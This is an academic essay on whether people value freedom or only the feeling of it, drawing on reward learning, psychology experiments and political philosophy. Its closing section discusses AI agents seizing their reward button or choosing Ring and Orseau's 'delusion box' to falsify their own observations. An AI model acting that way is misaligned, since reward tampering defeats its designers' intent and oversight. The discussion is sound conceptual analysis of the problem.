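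It follows that nobody can like a pattern in their sensations that they have never conceived of. They might find it rewarding if they came across it, but they can't plan to bring it about. (By "like", Byrnes means something closer to valuing than to the pleasure reaction that Berridge measures.) And people can like or dislike things that no reward mechanism could plausibly detect, such as the idea that the universe is infinite:

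| | Could set off a reward by itself | Can be liked and planned for |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in sensation that Marta has never conceived of | Yes | No |
| Sweetness, once she has a concept of it | Yes | Yes |
| The universe being infinite | No | Yes |

On this account, no one can value a percept until it has become a concept. That includes the feeling of lightness, which Marta couldn't seek until she had noticed it and begun to expect it in certain situations.

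De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, seems to disagree, because he thinks that we can value things we have never thought about. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. We can make such predictions because people's values depend on one another. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the total value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$ that the person values:

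$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of how $x$ turns out if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if $o$ doesn't happen. Suppose Marta has never considered a tax on leaving the country. She assigns 10 to being able to leave and 0 to being unable to. She would have a 90% chance of being able to leave without the tax and a 40% chance with it. If the tax has no intrinsic value for her and affects nothing else, its value is $4 - 9 = -5$.

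The disagreement is partly about words. De Font-Reaulx counts how Marta would judge the tax if she encountered it, whereas Byrnes counts only what she likes or dislikes now. On both accounts, she can value things she can't sense, and she has to represent the tax before she can plan to avoid it.

Byrnes reached his view by reasoning about how the brain probably works, and no experiment has established it. A newborn sucks milk but presumably has no concept of it, so Byrnes has to treat some of what babies do as reflex rather than liking. Even if he is right, his view doesn't make Marta more likely to value freedom than the feeling of freedom, because she has concepts of both. Which one she values depends on how credit for her rewards was divided between them.

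### One reward and two candidates

Suppose a learner's model contains two features, freedom ($F$) and felt freedom ($S$). They always occur together, and a reward of 1 always follows. The learner stores a weight for each feature and adds the two weights to predict the reward. After each trip it changes both weights by the same amount, which is a fraction $a$ of the error in its prediction:

$$\Delta w = a\,(1 - w_F - w_S)$$

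If both weights start at zero and $a = 0.1$, they develop as follows:

| Trip | Error on this trip | $w_F$ afterwards | $w_S$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Each weight settles at 0.5. Their sum is then 1, so the prediction is correct and learning stops. The learner now values being free and feeling free equally. It would assign a value of 0.5 to a future with either one alone.

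The learner's experience doesn't show that an equal split is correct. Any two weights that add up to 1, including 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, would have predicted every reward just as well. Byrnes makes the same point about rewards in general. If a learner suffers whenever someone catches it lying, it may come to dislike lying or only getting caught. Liking the reward signal itself is also consistent with any history of rewards, because the signal was present every time.

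Several things could make the split unequal. One is salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out. If the two features have different learning rates, $a_F$ and $a_S$, but still start at zero, the weight of freedom settles at

$$w_F = \frac{a_F}{a_F + a_S}$$

A lightness in the chest is probably more vivid than an inference about what guards would do. If the feeling's learning rate is three times as high, freedom ends up with a value of 0.25 and the feeling with 0.75. This supports the hedonist's view, although an abstract thought can also be vivid, especially for someone who has lived behind a closed border.

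Timing also matters, because credit goes mainly to what is active when the reward comes. If Marta was thinking about the guard's orders when the pleasure arrived, freedom should get more credit than if she was attending to how she felt. But the brain must keep some record of earlier events, since animals that fall ill avoid what they tasted a few hours before. The brain also seems to favour certain pairings from the start. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock, or to feel sick at a taste that precedes illness, but they don't easily learn to link a taste with a shock or a sound with illness. Nobody knows whether human brains have a similar bias toward crediting feelings over abstract states.

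What the learner already values also matters. Suppose that when Marta was a little girl, she felt the same lightness whenever she ran downhill, and a reward followed each time. If $w_S$ had already reached 1 before her first trip abroad, the trip would produce no error, and freedom would gain no weight. Psychologists call this blocking. If she had instead learned to value freedom before it ever made her feel light, freedom could block the lightness from gaining weight.

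The weights also change when one feature occurs without the other. Suppose Marta, whose weights are both 0.5, sometimes travels freely but is too tired to feel anything. If the reward still comes, perhaps because her sister is waiting on the platform, $w_F$ rises. On her next ordinary trip, the two weights add up to more than 1, so both fall slightly. After enough trips of both kinds, freedom has all the weight and the feeling has none. If no reward comes on the tired trips, the feeling ends up with all the weight. Experience can therefore determine what a learner values, but the result depends on when the rewards came, not on which feature deserved to be valued.

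Belief raises a further difficulty, because the feature $F$ in Marta's model is active only when she *thinks* she is free. At the moment of reward, she therefore never has the thought of being free without also believing it. She can separate being free from believing it afterwards, for example if she learns that the police had orders to arrest her on a trip she enjoyed, and the memory becomes unpleasant. She can also separate them in imagination, by picturing a future in which she wrongly believes she is free. Her model needs one variable for being free and another for believing it to do this. A learner with a single concept for both couldn't value one without the other, and there might be no fact about which of them it valued.

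### Learning from a picture that someone calls a goal

Experiments on people suggest that an outcome can be rewarding even if it wasn't already pleasant to sense. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) found that people could learn which actions to take when their only feedback was new images, meaningless in themselves, that stood for success. The images produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, may have helped shape those signals.

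*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports six experiments with a similar task. Participants saw an image and pressed one of three keys. In some blocks, a correct press produced the message "+1" and a wrong one produced "+0". In the others, each trial began with two abstract pictures, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal. A correct press then produced the goal picture, and a wrong one produced the nongoal picture. Each block had six images to learn, each shown 12 times.

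In the experiment closest to the one by McDougle and colleagues, the goal picture changed on every trial. People still learned from it, though less well than from points. They had no time to associate any one picture with something pleasant, so they must have used its status as the current goal.

Another experiment, with 54 participants, used between one and four pairs of pictures in a block. Even with one pair, people were roughly 3 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they learned from points. Their accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose, although they recognised the goals about equally well throughout. Molinaro and Collins think that keeping the goals in mind uses some of the working memory people need to learn which keys to press.

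If so, goals that follow a simple rule should be easier to learn from. The researchers tested this with 51 participants, who completed blocks of trials with eight shapes each. In some blocks, one feature identified the goals, for example when every filled shape was a goal. In others, participants had to combine shape, colour and filling to identify them. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, appearing equally often, but people learned better with the simple rule, by about 3 to 13 percentage points. They also recognised the goals more reliably in those blocks, but the difference in learning remained when the researchers controlled for recognition mistakes.

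In another experiment, where the goal pictures stayed the same throughout, people eventually learned from them about as well as from points. They had no preference between the goal and nongoal pictures at first, but increasingly came to prefer the goal pictures. This is a small example of step 3, in which something with no value of its own gains value by meeting a goal.

Goals can override ordinary rewards. Studies of choice usually ask people to pick the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the *worst* option. In three behavioural studies and one brain-imaging study, how well an option fitted the goal explained choices and brain activity better than how rewarding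 it was. They also found separate brain signals of expected reward.

Such results would make sense if reward measures progress toward a goal, an idea that Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, work out in more detail. They start from an old account of hunger and thirst as departures from a set point, and suggest that people also learn set points for things like financial security and moral worth. If $\theta$ is a person's present state, $\theta^*$ the desired state and $\theta'$ the state after an action, the reward is the reduction in distance:

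$$\text{reward} = \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert$$

If Marta's set point for freedom is 8 and she is at 2, a visa that takes her to 5 gives her a reward of 3. The idea that such set points work like hunger is still largely an analogy, although Juechems and Summerfield cite an experiment in which people who had to balance several assets chose partly by which one they needed.

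These experiments count against the idea that a reward must be a fixed sensation, because a picture that counted as success on one trial could be irrelevant on the next. Participants could see the goal pictures, whereas nobody can see freedom, but they couldn't see the property that made a picture worth getting. The experiments don't refute hedonism, however. Success is often pleasant, so participants may have wanted the pleasure of getting the answer right and treated the pictures as signs of it. Molinaro and Collins also studied undergraduates who took part for course credit and pursued simple goals that an experimenter had chosen.

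### Facts that nobody observes

If values can attach to hidden variables, they can concern facts that the person never learns. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes an AI that tries to find out what Wentworth wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. If one world contains a genocide in a country that the pictures don't show, he would rank it as highly as an otherwise similar world without the genocide, though he would much prefer the world without it. If he sometimes notices mass graves in a picture of a news broadcast and ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

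An AI can confuse what a person values with the person's estimate of it. Wentworth models a person as an agent whose utility $u$ depends on $X$, the variables in her world model. She can't observe most of these variables, so she chooses the action with the highest expected utility, $E[u(X)]$. This expectation may be badly wrong, because $u(X)$ depends on how things are, not on her estimates. For example, she may prefer that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out whether they have.

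Wentworth argues that a person can value things she never thinks about, because she can act on her utility without calculating all of it. She only has to know how it changes with the things her actions affect. When Marta chooses between two trains, she can ignore a prisoner in a country she has never heard of, because his freedom will be the same whichever train she takes. If she later gets a chance to help him, she will take his freedom into account. This also means that we can't tell from her behaviour what she values about people whose lives she will never affect.

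Wentworth's agent has its values by stipulation, like the stamp-collecting robot, so it shows only that such values are possible. He thinks people are similar because he wants others to be happy, rather than merely to look happy to him, but a hedonist can doubt that this is what Wentworth ultimately wants. Credit assignment, however, explains how a person could come to have such values.

Basing values on hidden variables also creates the problem that gives the essay its title. The variables are parts of the person's model, so what makes one of them correspond to something in the world? "Tree" seems to correspond to something, because trees form a pattern that even an alien with very different ideas could find useful for making predictions. But Wentworth also considers someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist.

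### When a better theory has no place for the concept

In a 2011 paper on artificial agents, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent defines its goal in terms of its model of the world, then adopts a better model in which the goal is no longer well defined. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that serves people faithfully for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything is conscious. When it applies its old values to this new picture, it no longer values human lives above those of ants.

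Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, explains why such crises are likely. People adopt hidden variables partly because they are convenient. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. Modeling every connection between them takes ten links, but treating them all as effects of one hidden condition, depression, takes only five. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. But by the time people hear this view, they already want to get rid of depression.

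Demski imagines an AI that understands all the separate problems people group together as depression but has no concept of depression itself. The AI would be making a mistake if it convinced people that depression had been cured, or if it adopted their cruder model. He suggests it should use whatever model people would trust to track what they care about. People often trust someone else's judgement in this way. For example, a patient might believe that an excellent psychiatrist can judge how depressed he is better than he can.

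People's efforts to check whether they are free are also some evidence about what they value. If Marta cared only about believing that she was free, her belief would be enough, and she would have no reason to ask a lawyer whether an old warrant could still stop her at the border. A hedonist could answer that she wants to avoid a nasty surprise. That may be part of her reason, but it wouldn't explain why she might ask for a cousin she doesn't expect to hear from again.

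Someone can value a concept such as freedom terminally, or for its own sake, even if it doesn't correspond to anything exact, because whether a value is terminal depends on why the person holds it, not on whether anything could satisfy it. This is true even when the concept applies to nothing at all. Demski describes an ontological crisis in which a person whose whole morality depends on keeping the ghosts of her ancestors happy learns that there are none. She might go on being honest and diligent without the old explanation, give up everything she had justified by it, or try to work out which of her values she would have had anyway. She may not trust her first reaction. But before she learned the truth, she did want the ghosts to be happy for their own sake.

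In the other case, the concept fits the world roughly, and new facts show that it was never precise. As Sotala recounts, American law once gave a landowner control of the air above his land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of aeroplanes, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A farmer who had always valued control over his land might not have been able to say whether he minded an aircraft passing far overhead, and there may have been no answer until he thought about it. He could still have valued his control over the fields for its own sake.

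Freedom is more like the farmer's control than like the ghosts. Some conditions clearly count, such as the absence of a guard with orders to stop Marta, and others are unclear. Suppose a computer at the border never stops anyone, but quietly raises the fares of people it expects not to come back. Marta may be unable to determine from her concept of freedom whether this makes her less free. If so, her value is indeterminate in this case, though she still clearly doesn't want anyone to lock her in.

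Valuing only signals wouldn't avoid the problem, because "pleasure" and "the feeling of freedom" are also concepts that people use to organise what they notice about themselves. A better theory of the brain may divide these concepts in unexpected ways. Neuroscientists have already split the ordinary idea of enjoying a reward into "wanting" and "liking". Someone who had decided that she ultimately wanted only pleasure would then have to work out which of several brain processes she had meant.

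## Valuing freedom as such, particular freedoms, and the feeling of control

Marta wants to cross the border, visit her sister, read foreign newspapers and complain about the government without losing her job. When she says "I value freedom," she may only be summarizing wants like these. If so, asking whether she values freedom or the feeling of it means asking a separate question about each want.

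In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, the political philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes two ways of talking about freedom. We can say that Marta is free to do a particular thing, such as board the train, or that she has a certain amount of freedom overall. Someone who values freedom as such cares about the overall amount, though some philosophers doubt that this amount is worth caring about.

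### Thirty-seven countries she will never visit

Suppose Marta is allowed to travel to 40 countries but only ever wants to go to three of them. If her government closes the other 37 to her, it isn't obvious that she has lost anything.

Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) suggests that she may not have lost anything important. He denies that people have a general right to liberty. A rule that makes a street one-way takes away some liberty, but nobody expects the city to justify it the way it would have to justify a ban on political speech. Dworkin thinks the ban is worse because it injures or demeans people, not because it takes away more liberty.

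Will Kymlicka reaches a similar conclusion in *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (1990), using Charles Taylor's comparison between London and communist Albania. Albania banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Most Londoners stop at traffic lights every day, while only some worship, so someone who counted obstructed actions might conclude that Albania was freer. Kymlicka argues that we should ask which particular liberties serve people's important interests, and that the total amount of freedom adds nothing to the answer.

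Carter thinks this way of counting is mistaken. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves almost every longer course of action open to her, whereas a state that suppresses religion must close off many. He also argues, in *The independent value of freedom* (1995) and later work, that freedom has "non-specific" value, which we can't fully explain by the value of the particular things a person is free to do.

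One reason for believing this is that people don't know what they will want. Suppose each of the 37 countries has an independent 2% chance of becoming somewhere Marta badly wants to go. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.98^{37} \approx 0.53$$

So she has a good reason to object to the closure, even though she can't name a country she minds losing. People similarly want some money in reserve without knowing what they will spend it on.

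A follower of Kymlicka could reply that the value still comes entirely from particular trips, and that Marta just doesn't know which. The argument also makes freedom valuable as a means, so a person could value freedom as such without valuing it for its own sake. To find out whether Marta values it for its own sake, we would have to ask whether she would still mind the closure if she were certain she would never want to visit any of the 37 countries.

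Carter's claim is sometimes put in a stronger form, that freedom has value independently of all its consequences. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues against this stronger form, and holds that freedom is an "enabler", which lets certain actions have value but adds none of its own. Applause for a president, for example, is worth something only if the audience was free not to clap, but on this view that freedom is not a second good in addition to the applause.

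Many people seem to value freedom as such, whether or not they are right to. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in 10 countries, asking them to compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority gave answers implying that they valued freedom intrinsically. Most ranked how free the sets were by rules based on set size, which is closer to Carter's view than to Kymlicka's. Their judgements of which sets made people better off varied much more.

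### Whatever fits the description

A woman who says she wants to live in the freest country in Europe could mean whichever country that is, or she could mean Portugal, which she thinks is the freest. Philosophers call the first desire *de dicto*, because she wants whatever fits a description, and the second *de re*, because she wants a particular thing. If she comes to believe that Estonia is freer, she will want to live there if her desire is *de dicto*, but will still want to live in Portugal if it is *de re*.

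Marta's desire for freedom as such is *de dicto*. She wants whatever being free consists in, and if she learns that it requires something she hadn't thought of, such as privacy, she will start to want that too. She still wants the condition itself rather than its description, just as the woman who wants to live in the freest country wants to live in an actual country.

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that there is something wrong with people whose only moral concern is *de dicto*, meaning a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He was trying to explain why a good person's motives follow her moral judgements. Suppose she means to vote for one party because she thinks it right, and then an argument persuades her that she ought to vote for another. She will normally become motivated to vote for the other party. Smith thinks this happens because moral judgements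 motivate rational people directly. Philosophers who deny this need another explanation, and an obvious one is that she has a standing *de dicto* desire to do what is right.

Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends. He says that someone who cared about these things only because they turned out to be right would have a fetish. He compares her to a man in Bernard Williams's example who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man saves his wife because she is his wife *and* because morality permits it, Williams thinks he has had "one thought too many".

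Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) replies that a person can want to do right and also care directly about her friends. The desire to do right may even lead her to develop new direct concerns. James Dreier (2000) proposes that good people have a second-order desire to care directly about whatever is right. Hallvard Lillehammer (1997) argues that it is sometimes admirable to act from the *de dicto* desire itself, particularly when direct concern fails. A man who no longer loves his sick wife but looks after her because he thinks he ought to doesn't seem to have a fetish. These replies leave Smith with the more modest claim that it's bad to care about *nothing but* doing right, which is plausible but which his opponents can accept.

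The charge applies only partly to freedom, because "free" has more content than "right". A person who wants only to do right doesn't know what to do until she has worked out what is right, while someone who wants people to be free already knows to oppose locked gates. But someone could still fetishize freedom as a miser fetishizes money. If Marta kept adding to her options and never cared about anything she could do with them, we would probably think something had gone wrong. We might think the same of a campaigner who wanted prisoners to be free but felt nothing when a particular prisoner walked out to meet his daughter.

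The replies to this charge also apply to freedom. Marta can value freedom as such and also care directly about seeing her sister. Her general concern is useful where her particular concerns don't apply, for example when a new law affects people she has never met and doesn't much like. Crossing this border is an *instance* of being free, not a means to it, so she need not think of the crossing as a mere tool. Even if the charge succeeded completely, it would not support hedonism, since a fetishist about freedom would want real options, just as a miser wants real coins.

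### What people pay to choose for themselves

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure whether people value choice apart from what they get by choosing. This is hard because choosing for oneself usually leads to better results. So researchers make the results equally good, or work out how much they differ, and see whether people still prefer to choose.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to make a decision, apart from the outcomes it brings. In the first part of the experiment, a participant could keep the right or hand it to a partner, and she stated how hard the partner would have to work for the two options to be equally good. Each option amounted to a lottery, because effort affected the chance of success. In the second part, she said how many points each lottery was worth to her with no decision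 attached. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she had been indifferent between the two options but later valued the lottery from keeping control at 90 points and the one from handing it over at 130. Keeping the decision must then have been worth about 40 points to her in itself. Most participants placed a positive value on the right itself.

This shows that people value something besides the money. But the participant had the right to decide, knew she had it and may have enjoyed having it, so the 40 points could be for any of these.

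Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, analysed data from 50 people who picked one shape from each pair of coloured shapes. In half the trials a correct pick won £10, and in the other half a wrong one lost £10. The experimenters told participants to discover the rules, *if any*, that made some shapes better. No such rules existed, so everybody was right half the time. After 120 trials, participants could pass each decision to a computerised advisor whose success rate and fee they could see. The experimenters chose the advisors so that delegating was the better option on half the trials.

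Participants delegated only 29% of the time. They kept the decision on about 47% of the trials where they should have delegated, and made the opposite mistake on about 5% of the trials where they should have kept it. In the trials with gains, an advisor had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not, although participants could expect to make only £5 by picking for themselves. An advisor who is right 80% of the time and charges £1 is worth about £7, so people would usually have turned him down.

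| | Trials with gains | Trials with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of choosing for oneself | £5.00 | −£5.00 |
| Advisor's value at which people were indifferent | £8.15 | −£0.82 |
| Amount given up to keep control | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| The same, allowing for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

Participants thought, on average, that they were right 57% of the time. The last row adjusts for this, and most of the premium remains. The premium also appears in other tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) in which participants could bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings.

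Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money and kept control anyway, "presumably for psychological gains". The evidence that they knew is suggestive. On average, participants estimated fairly accurately how often they had delegated well, but those who delegated better were only somewhat more likely to think they had. The psychological gains are an assumption. Someone who gives up £3 to make her own decision may be paying for a feeling, or she may just want to make the decision herself, and the experiment can't distinguish these motives.

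It also isn't clear that the premium measures how much participants value *freedom*. A participant who delegated did so voluntarily and could decide for herself on the next trial. She had nearly the same options either way, so by a measure like Carter's she was about as free when she delegated, but she gave up picking the shape herself.

Later experiments on why people value decision rights have produced conflicting results. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, compared independence from others, power and self-reliance as motives in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, found instead that most of their participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed freedom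 or power. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, tested whether people dislike interference with their pay. Most would spend nothing to reduce it when it made no practical difference, but the minority who would pay gave up a meaningful part of their earnings. These motives probably vary with the task and the person, so it would be risky to infer from any one experiment that people in general value freedom for its own sake.

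### The prospect of choosing and the pleasure of it

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed participants one cue that signaled an upcoming choice and another that signaled they would not get to choose, with the same money at stake. Participants said they liked the choice cue more, and it also came with more activity in the ventral striatum.

Participants saw the cue before they had chosen anything, so the study isolates the *belief* that a choice is coming, together with whatever that belief makes people feel. The scans can't show what participants valued. The prospect of choosing may please someone because she wants to choose, as with the thought of Moore's glass of port. Activity in the striatum can accompany "wanting" as well as "liking", so the scans alone don't show that participants felt pleasure.

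People may have learned to like choice because choosing for themselves usually gets them more of what they like. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, a 2019 review, suggests that good results that follow our own actions reinforce our preference for choice. The preference can persist even when choosing takes more effort and brings no better result, as we would expect if the brain attributed past rewards partly to choice. Marta's brain might have done the same with freedom.

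In *Choosing to choose or not*, Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022) tested whether choosing is also enjoyable in itself. In their first experiment, 107 students opened boxes on a screen to collect points. In one block of 50 trials they picked which of two boxes to open, and in another they clicked on the box the computer had picked. When asked which kind of block they would rather repeat, 81% preferred to pick for themselves.

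They also enjoyed picking for themselves more than having the computer pick, rating the two 6.5 and 5.0 on a nine-point scale. The difference in a student's enjoyment helped predict her preference, but the difference in how many points she thought she had won did not. In further experiments, the preference was weaker when people only thought about the task without making choices, and when they had to do a second mental task at the same time. Shoval and colleagues conclude that much of the preference comes from the experience of choosing, since a lifelong association between choice and good results shouldn't disappear because someone is busy.

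This is some of the best evidence for the view that people want the feeling, but it doesn't seem to be a feeling of control. After the first block, students who had picked for themselves enjoyed themselves more than the others but felt hardly more in control (4.8 against 4.4, a difference that could easily be chance). A clear difference in control appeared only after the second block, when everyone had seen both versions and may have guessed what the experimenters expected. The difference in enjoyment also accounted for only about 16% of the variation in what students preferred, and some of them may have enjoyed picking because they wanted to pick. The effect of a second task is ambiguous, because these students were deciding whether to make 50 more choices, not whether to keep the ability to choose. Similarly, a citizen who is too busy to vote this year may still care a great deal about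 having a vote.

The sequence of points was the same for everyone, so the students' picks had no effect on what they won. They enjoyed an influence they only believed they had, much like Locke's man in the locked room. Their preference shows that an illusion of influence can attract people who don't know it is an illusion. Researchers would have to tell the students that their picks had no effect to find out whether the illusion would satisfy them.

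### An experiment that could separate them

A researcher could build two versions of the box task with the same average winnings. On the stiff machine, a person's pick decides which box opens, but the cursor lags and jumps so that she feels as though someone else is moving it. On the smooth machine, everything responds instantly, but her pick has no effect and a box opens at random. Participants would try both, and the researcher would keep only those who felt more in control on the smooth one. She would then explain how the machines work, let participants check, and ask how much they would pay to use one or the other for an hour.

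People should pay for the smooth machine if they want to feel in control, and for the stiff one if they want to *be* in control. But after the explanation, they would know that their picks on the smooth machine did nothing, so those who wanted only to believe they were in control would also prefer the stiff one. Knowing the truth might also spoil the feeling of control.

An experiment could avoid both problems by having participants choose on behalf of a stranger. The stranger would use one of two smooth machines that look and feel identical, and would know only that half of all such machines obey the user. His beliefs and feelings would be the same whichever machine he got. A participant who paid for him to have the machine that obeys would seem to value his actually being in control. The spectators in *Freedom counts* also couldn't expect to enjoy the options themselves, but they may have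 been thinking about how the options would make other people feel.

A hedonist could say that the participant pays for the pleasant thought of having helped. A participant who cares a lot about control over her own life could also refuse to pay because one random box is as good as another. The result would be more informative if the choices mattered to the stranger, but then the working machine would also get him more of what he wants, and it would be hard to tell whether the participant was paying for that or for his control.

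### Feeling free by wanting less

People can also come to feel free without any machine or false belief. Marta's schoolfriend Ana stayed in the old country. At twenty she wanted to do ten things, and the government allowed four of them. By forty she no longer wanted to do the other six, and she says quite sincerely that she feels free. If $W$ is the set of things she wants to do and $O$ is the set of things open to her, her feeling may depend on something like the share of her wants that she is able to act on:

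$$\text{share} = \frac{|W \cap O|}{|W|}$$

The share has risen from $4/10$ to $4/4$, though $O$ hasn't changed. Suppose the government then legalises foreign films. She enjoys them, and they make her want to see Paris, study abroad and emigrate, all of which are still forbidden. She can now act on five of her eight wants, so the share falls to about 0.63, and she probably feels less free even though she has more freedom than before.

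Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls wants like Ana's adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's account, the change happens without the person's awareness, through a tendency to reduce the discomfort of wanting what she can't have. He distinguishes it from deliberate "character planning", as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what is in his power.

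The case of the contented slave led Berlin to correct his definition of negative liberty. Under the new definition, a person's freedom depends on the options open to her, whether or not she wants to take them. It is easier to explain why unwanted options matter if freedom as such matters. A philosopher who cares only about particular liberties can also say that Ana is badly off, but only if the value of those liberties depends on her interests and not on her present wants.

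Ana's wants changed without her noticing, so she never chose to trade freedom for a feeling of freedom. Her contentment therefore isn't evidence that the feeling was all she ever valued. The Stoic's case seems more revealing because he chose to change his wants, but he may believe that being free consists in wanting only what one can have. If so, he is seeking freedom as he understands it, and his peace of mind is a result.

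Elster suggests a partial test for whether a want has adapted to necessity. If a person is free to do a thing or not to do it, necessity can't be what made her want it. Suppose the border is closed and Ana says she would rather stay at home. We can't tell whether she likes her home or has given up on leaving. If the border opened and she still stayed, we would have more reason to believe her, though her old habit of not wanting to travel might take years to wear off.

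## Signals as proxies in agents trained on reward

Ana's feeling of freedom gradually stopped matching how free she was, and she didn't plan it. An agent that understands how its own signals arise could cause such a mismatch on purpose, but whether it would want to depends on what it values.

### The campaign and the device

Suppose Marta never left her old country. If she does nothing, her chance of becoming free is 0.1. She feels free with probability 0.95 when she is free and 0.05 when she isn't. She can join a campaign to open the border, which would raise her chance of freedom to 0.8, with a penalty of 0.1 for effort and risk. Or she can buy a device that is certain to make her feel free but leaves her chance of freedom at 0.1, with a penalty of 0.05.

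If Marta values being free, and this is worth 1 to her, the campaign scores $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.70$ and the device scores $0.1 - 0.05 = 0.05$. If she values feeling free, she has to allow for the campaign failing and for the feeling being wrong:

$$P(\text{feels free} \mid \text{campaign}) = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

The campaign then scores 0.67 and the device 0.95, so she buys the device.

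If she values believing that she is free, her score depends on how confident she expects to be afterwards. After the campaign she will feel free with probability 0.77, and should then be about 99% confident that she is free. If she doesn't feel free, she should be about 17% confident. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.8, which is the campaign's chance of success. The device doesn't help, because she would know where the feeling came from and would stay 10% confident. To fool her, the device would have to make her forget that she bought it and give her a false memory of having campaigned. She would then feel free and be about 99% confident that she is.

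| Option | If she values being free | If she values feeling free | If she values believing she is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Campaign | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Device | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Device with a false memory | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Without the device, Marta would campaign whether she values freedom, the belief that it has been achieved, or the feeling that accompanies it, so even years of watching her campaign wouldn't tell us which she values. We can use the ordinary device to learn whether she values the feeling, but we need the false memory to learn whether she values freedom or the belief. This is because someone who expects to reason well from honest evidence can expect to become more confident of something only by making it more likely.

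Marta may also value both freedom and the feeling, as a learner would if it had divided the credit for its rewards between them. If freedom gets a weight of $w$ and the feeling gets $1-w$, the campaign scores $0.67 + 0.03w$ and the device scores $0.95 - 0.9w$, so she campaigns if $w$ is above about 0.30. She would turn the device down if she cared equally about both, but if she gave freedom a weight of 0.25, she would buy it despite caring about freedom. A single choice therefore shows which value prevailed between those two options, but not that it is her only value.

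### Agents that control their own inputs

Designers of artificial agents face this problem because they can usually reward only what they can measure. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of designers who train an AI by pressing a reward button when it puts an apricot on a plate. They intend the only effective way to get the reward to be putting a real apricot on the plate. But a capable enough AI could also take control of the button or the channel that carries its signal.

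Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this possibility mathematically. Their agents resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideally rational agent, which no real computer could run. They gave each agent access to a "delusion box", a program that could change the agent's observations in any way it liked before it received them. They then compared four kinds of agent:

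- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward that appears in its observations.
- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal quickly, where its observations determine whether it has reached the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to have experiences that it considered improbable.

Ring and Orseau argue that all of these except the knowledge-seeking agent will choose the box. For the reinforcement-learning agent, suppose that $p$ is its probability that the box exists and $r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. The largest possible reward is 1. Choosing the box is worth at least $p$, because if the box exists the agent gets the full reward. Not choosing it is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. The agent should therefore choose the box whenever

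$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the prediction-seeking agent chooses the box because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't consistently choose it, presumably because it learns little from observations it arranged itself.

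This result is less surprising given that all of these agents have goals defined by their observations. The box gives them exactly what they want. Even the "goal-seeking" agent aims only to see signs that it has reached its goal. These agents are like the version of Marta who values the feeling, and Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't show that every intelligent agent is like this.

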